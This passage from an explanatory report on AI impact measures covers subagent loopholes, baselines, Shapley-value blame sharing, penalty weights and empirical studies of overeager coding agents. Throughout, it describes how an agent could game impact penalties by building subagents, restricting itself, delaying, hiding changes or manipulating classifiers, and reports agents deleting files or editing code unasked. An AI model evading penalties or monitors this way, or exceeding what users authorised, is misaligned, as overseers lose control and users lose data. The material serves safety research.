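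Penalties on losses are harder to evade. In another layout the red button is 15 moves away, so the baseline is γ¹⁵, or 0.21, and the agent has to give its own legs to the subagent. Without legs, the agent's attainable utility falls to 0. The subagent can't fix this by pressing the red button, because the auxiliary reward is available only once and none would be left to attain. The agent can avoid the penalty only if the subagent stays ready to go to the red button on request.

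The difference between gains and losses comes from one inequality:

attainable utility of the agent ≤ attainable utility of the agent and subagent acting together.

Any minimum for the left-hand side also applies to the right-hand side, but a maximum for the left doesn't limit the right. AUP penalizes changes in both directions, so the subagent has to keep the agent's ability constant. Armstrong compares this to someone who carries very little cash but always has a bank card. For example, if only the subagent has legs, it can stay near the red button and promise to take exactly eight turns to reach it if the agent ever asks, which the agent never does.

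| What the penalty counts | Example | Stepwise baseline, no rollouts | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in chosen features, whoever causes them | Coarse-graining | Evaded | Holds |
| Losses in the agent's own ability | Relative reachability | Evaded | Holds |
| Gains in the agent's own ability | The part of AUP that should limit power | Evaded | Mostly evaded |

With many auxiliary rewards, the subagent would have to satisfy many constraints at once. Armstrong replies that a capable subagent could probably manage this, since he found ways to do it himself in simple cases. The penalty also doesn't have to be zero, only lower than for other ways of doing the task.

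Including the subagent's abilities in the penalty is an obvious fix, but the designer then needs a way to recognise subagents. Armstrong points out that the agent could use a brainless machine that only moves straight ahead, or even a rolling boulder. It makes little sense to ask what a boulder could attain by choosing another direction, since it can't choose.

### Krakovna's replies

In the comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Krakovna replied that a stepwise baseline without rollouts misses all delayed effects, with or without subagents. An inaction rollout includes whatever the subagent will do, so the agent is penalized for building any subagent that later earns an auxiliary reward. A designer could choose auxiliary rewards that every subagent would earn, such as one for reaching any state other than the one before the subagent existed.

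Armstrong answered that rollouts in effect turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that starts when the agent builds the subagent. The last column of the table then applies, so gains in ability still go unpenalized. In an earlier version of his gridworld, robots can learn to teleport, and teleporting is the only way to reach the red button. With rollouts, the subagent can't press the button without causing a penalty, but it can learn to teleport.

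He also doubted that anyone could define a subagent in general, and argued that penalizing an agent for building one can work only if the penalty is larger than the one for doing the task safely. Otherwise, the agent might incur one small penalty for building the subagent and none afterward, while any safe and useful plan might incur more.

Krakovna replied that her auxiliary reward requires the designer to recognise only the starting state, not subagents. That is true, but the reward also responds to every other change. In the table world, moving the vase to the shelf would trigger it, so the measure would be close to saturated. She agreed that the size of the penalty matters and said she had only wanted to show that building a subagent incurs some penalty. She added that the agent might gain from the change of baseline, because stepwise rollouts can repeatedly penalise a car for steering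 round bends, and an inaction baseline does not.

They therefore agreed that the stepwise baseline needs rollouts, and that rollouts make this baseline behave like an inaction baseline once the agent has built a subagent. They did not settle whether any practical set of auxiliary rewards would give building a subagent a larger penalty than doing the task safely.

Even the agreed part requires the rollout to match what the agent really does. If the rollout assumes some other policy, the agent can program the subagent to preserve the agent's abilities only while the agent follows that policy. Once the agent deviates, the subagent no longer has to preserve those abilities. With an inaction rollout, the agent might signal the subagent with some almost harmless action.

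### The same fault without a subagent

The robot that blocked itself from going south lowered its penalty without any help. Armstrong regards building a subagent as another case of the same fault. In the two-button world, the robot could disable its ability to turn while walking, then take the short route past the red button without becoming more able to press it.

In the most extreme case, the agent seals itself inside the subagent, which promises to obey orders the agent will never give. The result is the original agent with fewer restrictions.

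Some self-restrictions make an agent safer, as when a cleaning robot locks its own water valve before entering a room full of electronics. But an agent can also game the measure by giving up only the abilities that the auxiliary rewards track and keeping all the others.

A designer might therefore use the task reward itself as the auxiliary reward, so that the agent can't give up the measured ability without also giving up success. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent can get around this with a small delay. Suppose it can build a subagent in ten turns. It programs the subagent to waste one turn if it is ready on time, and to start work immediately if it is ready one turn late. At every stage, the expected reward is then the same whether the agent builds or pauses for a turn, so building never incurs a penalty.

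Nayebi handles subagents with a rule instead of a measure. In his framework, creating a subagent is an explicit action, and every subagent must inherit the agent's objectives, including deference to humans. This rule covers copies of a program but not boulders, which can't have objectives. Nayebi also proves that if an attacker could have altered an agent arbitrarily, no general procedure can determine whether it will ever break the rules, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

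### Many small steps

Suppose an agent drains a 1,000-litre pond, either all at once or one litre at a time, and nothing else changes the water level. The designer calculates each penalty using the stepwise baseline and adds up the penalties.

| Penalty for each step | One step of 1,000 litres | 1,000 steps of 1 litre |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in litres | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Square of the difference | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
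| Difference, ignoring anything under 5 litres | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1 if anything differs | 1 | 1,000 |

Only the plain difference gives the same total whether the agent makes a large change all at once or in small steps. A designer might prefer the square or the cut-off because both barely penalize ordinary work, but both also let the agent lower its total by dividing a large change into small ones. The inaction baseline avoids this problem because it always compares the pond with a full one, so an empty pond gets the same score however the agent emptied it.

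Nayebi tracks the gradual loss of human control with a meter that runs from 0 to 1. Each action raises the meter by an amount the designer sets according to the action's risk, plus random noise. An agent that follows the rules never takes an action that is expected to raise the meter more than a no-op would. If a no-op adds nothing, this rules out every action with any risk, which prevents accumulation but leaves the agent little to do. The guarantee is also weak over long periods. The chance that such an agent's meter passes a level λ within T rounds is at most e^(−λ²/2T), which is 99.9% for λ = 0.5 and T = 100.

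### Many agents, and a laser

Now suppose the fish in the pond need at least 200 litres, and 1,000 agents take one litre each. If any one agent had stayed away, the pond would hold one litre and the fish would still have died. Each agent's effect on the fish is 0, as it was for each voter in the 11–0 election.

Armstrong and Levinstein recognise that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. They suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and what they produce, but call this a patch. This indifference might stop the AIs from conspiring, but it would not save the fish, because each AI would plan as if it were the only one taking water.

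Two agents can together cause a large change while each scores low on impact. In one example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and people want to deflect it with a laser. A single low-impact AI would refuse to help, because saving the Earth is a very large impact. The designers therefore build two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice's task is to give the correct x-coordinate for the laser, but she cares only about worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds nobody supplies the y-coordinate and the laser misses, so giving the right answer has almost no impact. Bob reasons the same way about the y-coordinate. Both AIs are almost certainly on, so the laser gets both coordinates and deflects the asteroid.

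Armstrong and Levinstein hope that this allows the one large effect people want and no others, since each AI must still have a low impact when the other is off. But this condition doesn't restrict effects that occur only when both are on. They give the example of a plan under which nothing happens if one AI is off, but a nuclear war starts if both are on. The scheme also requires that the AIs can't observe each other. A robot that assumed its partner was off while watching it move would have to invent strange explanations for the movement, and would behave unpredictably.

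### Sharing out a joint effect

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, divides a group's effect among its members. Imagine the members joining one at a time. Each member's contribution is the change in the outcome when it joins, and its Shapley value is the average of this over every possible order. If v(Z) is the effect of a group Z acting without the others, and there are n members, the value for member i is

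φᵢ = Σ [ |Z|! (n − |Z| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(Z ∪ {i}) − v(Z) ],

where the sum runs over all groups Z that don't include i.

| Case | Effect of one AI if the other is off | Effect of one AI if the other is on | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both AIs are needed, as with the laser | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Either AI is enough | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

Assuming the other AI is off misses the first kind of case, and assuming it is on misses the second. The Shapley value detects both because it averages over the two assumptions. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) uses the Shapley value for a similar reason. Definitions of blame for a single agent can miss cases where a group could easily have prevented an outcome by coordinating, so the paper first assigns blame to the group and then divides it among its members.

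The shares always add up to the total effect. In the pond, each of the 1,000 agents gets 1/1,000 of the blame for the fish. This works much better as a penalty than a score of 0, because the combined penalty matches the damage. But a monitor that looked for agents with high scores would find none.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) applies the same formula to the separate actions of one agent. If a single agent took all the water, each litre would get 1/1,000 of the blame. Checking after each litre whether the fish were still alive would instead put all the blame on the 801st. The scores depend on a baseline policy, whose actions replace some of the agent's. In training, Li and colleagues use the agent's own policy as the baseline. An agent that always drained the pond would then score 0, so a measure of influence would need a different baseline.

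The formula can also include a subagent as a member. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) uses it to divide among the agents the part of an action's effect that passes through their later behaviour. In principle, an analyst could calculate how much of the effect of building a subagent comes from what the subagent then does. But the analyst first has to list the agents, which is again difficult in the boulder case.

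An agent may also be able to change its score by changing the list of agents. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) studies voters who split their votes among several false identities, which can change their Shapley value, a measure of power. Suppose a vault has four keys and any three open it. If an agent holds two keys and two others hold one each, the agent's Shapley value is 2/3. If it gives its keys to two independent subagents, one each, all four key-holders have a value of 1/4. The subagents then have 1/2 between them, and the agent itself has 0.

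*Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) proves that splitting can't raise the combined power of large voters above twice their share of the votes. An agent trying to avoid a penalty would want to lower its score, and the paper only conjectures that splitting can't lower it too much.

### What a measure would need

A measure that resists all these cases would need several properties, and most of them have a cost.

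- **It counts changes whoever carries them out.** Coarse-graining does this, but it also holds the agent responsible for what people freely choose to do in response. A commenter on Armstrong's post asks who is responsible when a couple's son breaks a vase, and notes that the answer depends partly on his age.
- **Its baseline dates from before the agent built anything.** The inaction baseline meets this condition, but it brings back the incentive to offset.
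- **Its total does not depend on how the agent divides up the work.** Plain differences and Shapley values achieve this for steps. For agents, someone else has to decide which of them belong together.
- **It compares all the AIs with none of them.** The laser and the pond each then have a joint effect of 1, although this doesn't show which AI to change.
- **If it measures ability, it measures the ability of people, not of the agent.** A robot can't improve such a score just by disabling itself or handing its work to a subagent. Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power has this property, provided that its model of the world includes what the subagent will do.

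## How well do the measures serve as penalties and monitors for AI systems?

A designer can subtract an influence score from an AI system's reward, as most proposals so far do, or have a program block every action that scores above a fixed limit. People can also monitor the score and decide how to respond to a high one.

Discounted relative reachability was 0.06 for shelving the vase and 0.63 for smashing it. With a penalty weight of 10, an agent will still prefer smashing the vase to doing nothing if smashing it earns more than 6.3. With a limit of 0.5, the agent can't smash the vase, whatever the reward. If a monitor alerts the owner at 0.5, the owner may reply that they were planning to throw the vase away anyway.

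A penalty has to keep impact in proportion to reward for every plan the agent might find, including plans the designer never imagined. A limit only has to separate acceptable plans from unacceptable ones, but its threshold has to represent the same amount of impact in every situation. A monitor can be less precise because a person reviews its alerts. For example, attainable utility gives the same score to breaking a vase and repairing a broken one, which makes it a bad penalty for a repair robot, but a person reading the alert can tell the two apart. That person needs few enough alerts to read them all and needs them in time to prevent damage, which a record of influence already exercised can't provide.

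A score that works as a monitor can fail as a penalty. A high score may be a good sign of harm when the agent chooses its plans without regard to the score. But an agent that gains by scoring low will look for plans that score low, and some of those are harmful. It might restrict its own future actions, undo a finished task or build a subagent. A developer can cause the same problem by accident by retraining a system after every alert until the alerts stop, which in effect trains the system against the monitor. An agent also has a reason to keep its score down if it expects people to interrupt it after an alert.

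Penalties have a further weakness if the system develops its own goals during training. Turner hoped that an impact measure might stop a powerful agent with an imperfect objective from doing great damage. *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* replies sceptically that a designer can add the penalty to the training objective, but the trained system may pursue a different objective that lacks the penalty. A limit or monitor that runs outside the system does not depend on the system's goals.

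How much an impact measure must accomplish also depends on what it is used for. *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* describes using one to correct small errors in a goal that is already roughly right, to take precautions while testing a possibly dangerous system, to restrict early AIs built for narrow tasks, and to help researchers think more clearly. Correcting small errors demands the least of the measure, because the goal itself rules out most disasters. Lindner and colleagues suggest a use between penalty and monitor, in which a high score prompts the system to ask its designer for feedback. This would help most when the task reward and the penalty conflict.

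### How strong should the penalty be?

A designer could set the penalty's weight by starting so high that the agent does nothing, then lowering it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the agent might still do nothing after a million reductions, and that the next one might skip the safe range and make the agent dangerous. There may also be no safe range.

Turner analysed the problem by asking at what weight each plan becomes the agent's best. Suppose an agent maximises its reward minus λ times its impact, and has three plans. Doing nothing has no reward and no impact. A reasonable plan has a reward of 0.4 and an impact of 1. A catastrophic plan has a reward of 1, because the designer made a mistake in the reward function. A plan with more reward and more impact overtakes a milder one when λ falls below

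(extra reward) / (extra impact).

The reasonable plan therefore overtakes doing nothing at λ = 0.4. If the catastrophe has an impact of 10, the catastrophe overtakes the reasonable plan at λ = 0.6/9, or about 0.067. The table shows the effect of a lower impact score for the catastrophe. It also lists the fixed limits that would lead the agent to choose the reasonable plan.

| Impact of the catastrophe | Penalty weights that work | Fixed limits that work |
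|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.067 to 0.4 | 1 to just under 10 |
| 3 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 1 to just under 3 |
| 2 | None | 1 to just under 2 |

A designer who starts at λ = 1 and keeps halving it will try 0.5 and then 0.25. In the top row, 0.25 produces the reasonable plan. In the middle row, the agent goes straight from doing nothing to the catastrophe, as Armstrong and Levinstein feared. Cutting λ by a fifth each time would have found the safe range. No step size helps in the bottom row, because as λ falls, the catastrophe overtakes doing nothing at 0.5, before the reasonable plan does.

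Lindner and colleagues point out that a penalty weight corresponds to an implied constraint on the agent. The reverse doesn't always hold, since the bottom row shows that some limits work where no weight does. But an agent with a limit of 9 will use all 9 units of impact for even the smallest gain in reward, while a penalty lowers its score for every unit.

Turner also worked out when a designer can be sure of a safe range without listing every plan. In one example, rewards run from 0 to 1, every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the best and worst reasonable plans differ in reward by at least 0.3. Once λ is low enough for a reasonable plan to appear, the designer can divide it by almost three before any catastrophe becomes the best plan. The first setting of λ still has to be strict enough, and Turner suggests basing it and the size of the steps on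 a tiny impact, such as that of making one paperclip.

This is consistent with Armstrong and Levinstein, who find no safe range when even a useful act has an enormous predicted impact, for instance because news of what the AI did affects AI research, economic policy and philosophy. The ratio of impacts that Turner relies on is then close to 1. Designers can use Turner's analysis to decide what to check, but it does not show that any existing measure passes, and a measure that gives almost no penalty to a subagent's work will fail. Naiff and Goel add that people may not notice when they have left the safe range, because the agent can foresee long-term effects that people cannot.

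Overman and Bayati, who adapt the attainable utility penalty to language-model agents, adjust its weight automatically according to observed failures.

### Objectivity, safety and usefulness

In a comment on Turner's proposal, *towards a new impact measure*, the AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah argued that it is hard for a measure to be objective (independent of human values) and safe (preventing every catastrophic plan) while still letting the agent do useful things. He noted that a penalty of 1.01 on every action except a no-op would meet nearly all of Turner's criteria for a good measure. If a task is worth at most 1, an agent under this penalty is perfectly safe but never does anything.

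The properties conflict because good and bad changes can be equally large. Shah's example was AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. If people had cared enough about human superiority at games, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe, even though it would have played the same moves. A measure that ignores values therefore has to allow AlphaGo in both cases or in neither.

Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and incurs a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose one reaction gives off ten kilograms of oxygen and another, equally productive, gives off one kilogram of poison. Any weighting of the penalty favours the poison, unless it is so high that the plant closes. The same measure would discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if that cost nothing.

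Their other challenges include unsafe no-ops, unwanted offsetting and rollouts that leave out the agent's next moves. They also say that, because of chaos, the penalty stops the agent from working if the world is highly sensitive to something it does in almost every task, such as moving around. The agent loses little when the world is sensitive only to unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, because it can avoid them.

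Turner replied to Shah that a measure can work without information about what people value if catastrophes usually involve an agent gaining too much power, while useful tasks need only a modest change in its abilities. This is a reason to expect catastrophes to have much larger impacts than useful plans, but it does not help with the poison, which need not make the AI any more powerful. Turner later accepted that Shah's three criteria were about right, and broadly shared the pessimism about using impact measures as a safeguard, though not about the value of studying them. Krakovna gives up some objectivity by putting human preferences into the features and their weights. This deals with the poison directly if someone has chosen features that distinguish it from oxygen.

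Armstrong and Levinstein exempt the benefits people want from the penalty. In their example, an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and if the AI is off, a random device picks one instead. People then announce whether the chosen stock beat all the others. The penalty compares only worlds in which they announce a success. An AI that always picks the winner exerts about 10 bits of optimisation power over the choice of stock, but to avoid the penalty it must leave the rest of the world looking as it would have after a lucky guess.

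The method needs a clear sign of success that could also occur without the AI, so it suits an AI that gives stock tips better than an assistant that does whatever people ask. A simpler version exempts the AI's message from the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the message could then be dangerous.

### What language-model agents can supply

The evidence for general impact penalties comes mostly from gridworlds and SafeLife, where the designer had a simulator and a defined no-op. A coding agent that works on a copy of someone's files operates under fairly similar conditions, but an assistant that advises people or acts on live services does not.

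| What the measures need | Coding agent in a sandbox | Assistant among people and live services |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Developers can run an action on a copy and inspect the result | Nobody can copy the people and companies that will react |
| No-op | The agent stops or asks a question, and the files stay as they are | Silence is also a reply, and may do harm |
| Outcome description | Files, running programs, network connections | No agreed list, especially for beliefs, skills and relationships |
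| Set of goals | Stated tasks and software tests, but no reliable estimate of how well the agent could serve each one | Mostly unstated, and they change during the conversation |

A language model can forecast the effects of its own actions in words, but penalizing it for large predicted effects gives it an incentive to understate them. Naiff and Goel suggest training a separate classifier on people's ratings of impact, after the model has learned how the world works. This classifier would not change every time the agent's model of the world did. They warn that the agent may still learn to manipulate the classifier.

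Recent tests of software agents mostly omit a full set of goals, because that is the hardest thing to supply. They instead compare what the agent did with what someone asked it to do.

### Counting changes that nobody asked for

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as overeager if the user did not explicitly or implicitly authorise it and it either changes the computer's state or reads something sensitive. In one of the paper's 500 scenarios, a user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder that holds two project files, two pieces of rubbish and the only backup of some passwords. Three of the four agent products tested deleted the backup.

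Qu and colleagues recorded every file before and after each run and logged the agent's commands. They then used fixed rules to check for forbidden changes. The test covered about 7,500 runs, with the agents' permission checks switched off. For the three language models that they tried in every product, the table gives the share of runs with at least one overeager action.

| Agent product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
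|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

OpenHands, which asks before continuing, completed as many tasks as the others, although its figures exclude runs that timed out. So at least on these tasks, restraint did not make the agents less useful. The result does not refute Shah, because the tests give up objectivity by relying on someone to write down what each user would and would not allow.

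The wording of that permission affects the result. In a smaller set of 76 scenarios, Qu and colleagues removed only the paragraph that stated what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Code's overeager rate rose from 0–3.9% to 15.8–21.1%, depending on the model. They argue that a test which spells out the limits measures an agent's ability to read them rather than infer them.

The formal measure closest to this is a coarse-grained comparison with the starting state. In a sandbox where only the agent changes the files, the starting-state and inaction baselines are the same. The added list of authorised changes removes the incentive to offset, because tidying away the rubbish never counts against the agent. The rule about sensitive reading goes beyond any comparison of files, because reading a password leaves them unchanged. But it increases what the agent could do next, which attainable utility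 or empowerment might capture.

The headline rate does not measure the amount of damage, because a run counts as overeager whether it deletes one file or a hundred. The rules also miss any harm that nobody anticipated. A person who rechecked 50 runs found no cases that the rules had missed, but about a quarter of the flagged runs were false alarms, all in one type of scenario.

Another weakness of tests with invented scenarios is that capable models may recognise them and behave better. To avoid this, Lim and Neo (2026) started with 100 real coding sessions in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They cut each session partway through and had another AI model play the user from there. In one version, this simulated user asked only "how" and "why" questions and never requested a change. Kimi K3 still edited files in 31 of the 100 cases, DeepSeek V4 Pro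 in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. For example, one agent was asked how feasible something was, and it built the thing before replying that it was fully feasible.

A judging model also scored each continuation for overeagerness from 1 to 10, based on how far the agent went beyond the user's wishes and how serious the consequences were. Across all the study's scenarios, the models' average scores were between 1.38 and 1.53, and about seven in ten continuations got a score of 1.

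This is further from the formal measures than the test by Qu and colleagues. The model that played the user also wrote the results of the agent's commands, so there were no computer states to compare. Deviation is a judgment of the agent's conduct against the baseline of the user's request, and consequence is a rough weight on that deviation.

The choice of outcome description was again a problem. A person who checked ten of the verdicts on the question-only sessions disagreed with three, because the agent had changed only comments or documentation. Lim and Neo kept the stricter rule, under which any edit counts. With the sample weighted to match all the sessions, only 55% of the flagged cases would have counted by the checker's standard.

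Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 sessions with real developers and found 16,118 supported episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to an agent. In 38.33% of the episodes, the agent broke an explicit instruction, and in 10.20% it went beyond the stated scope on its own initiative. An episode could count in both groups. The model classified 90.50% of the episodes as causing wasted effort and lost trust rather than irreversible damage, though its severity ratings matched the experts' exactly only 64% of the time.

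Unlike every formal measure, counting complaints doesn't require anyone to specify in advance what matters, because the developer's objection identifies it. But an agent that quietly deletes a file scores zero until somebody notices the file is gone and says so in the chat. Penalizing the agent for complaints would therefore reward it for hiding its changes.

### Measuring people's control over their own affairs

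Damage to files is easier to define than loss of control over one's life. In *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), the proxy is how an assistant behaves. The benchmark has 3,000 simulated requests that test six habits:

- asking clarifying questions
- not manipulating the user's values
- correcting misinformation
- leaving important decisions to the user
- encouraging learning
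- keeping social boundaries

A language model scores each reply by deducting points from 10. For example, an assistant loses 7 points for giving a student the answer when the student asked only for guidance. The 25 models tested in 2025 gave low to moderate support overall, and their strengths varied. Anthropic's models scored highest on average but lowest on not manipulating values.

Sturgeon and colleagues mention empowerment and Turner's POWER as related ideas but calculate neither. They score the assistant's replies but don't check whether users end up with more options or attain more goals. They advise against maximising the benchmark score. An assistant that maximised it would keep asking questions of an expert who had good reasons for wanting a quick answer.

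In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million real conversations with the assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They define an interaction as disempowering to the extent that it makes people's beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. A conversation usually doesn't reveal someone's true values, so they mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment.

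Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day out of 100 million. Signs that such a distortion had happened, such as the user acting on a false belief, appeared in 0.048%. Signs that users had acted against their own values, such as regret over a message the AI wrote, appeared in 0.018%. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, and was below 1% in those about software development.

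Unlike the formal scores of human power, the study by Sharma and colleagues defines disempowerment by outcomes rather than capacities. Someone who loses the ability to navigate by the stars but has a satellite device is not disempowered by this definition. Oberman's measure of guaranteed value would fall, because false directions could now leave the person stranded. Sharma and colleagues would detect nothing until that happened. Their study also has no baseline for what the same people would have believed or done without the AI. The lower bound that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derived for logs is closer to the formal measures, but it requires a record of what each user wanted.

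Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Training an assistant on short-term approval could therefore make the problem worse, and a developer might want to subtract the classifier's score from the approval signal. But the signs of actual harm include regret that users express in the chat, which an assistant could reduce either by giving better advice or by making people less likely to come back and complain.
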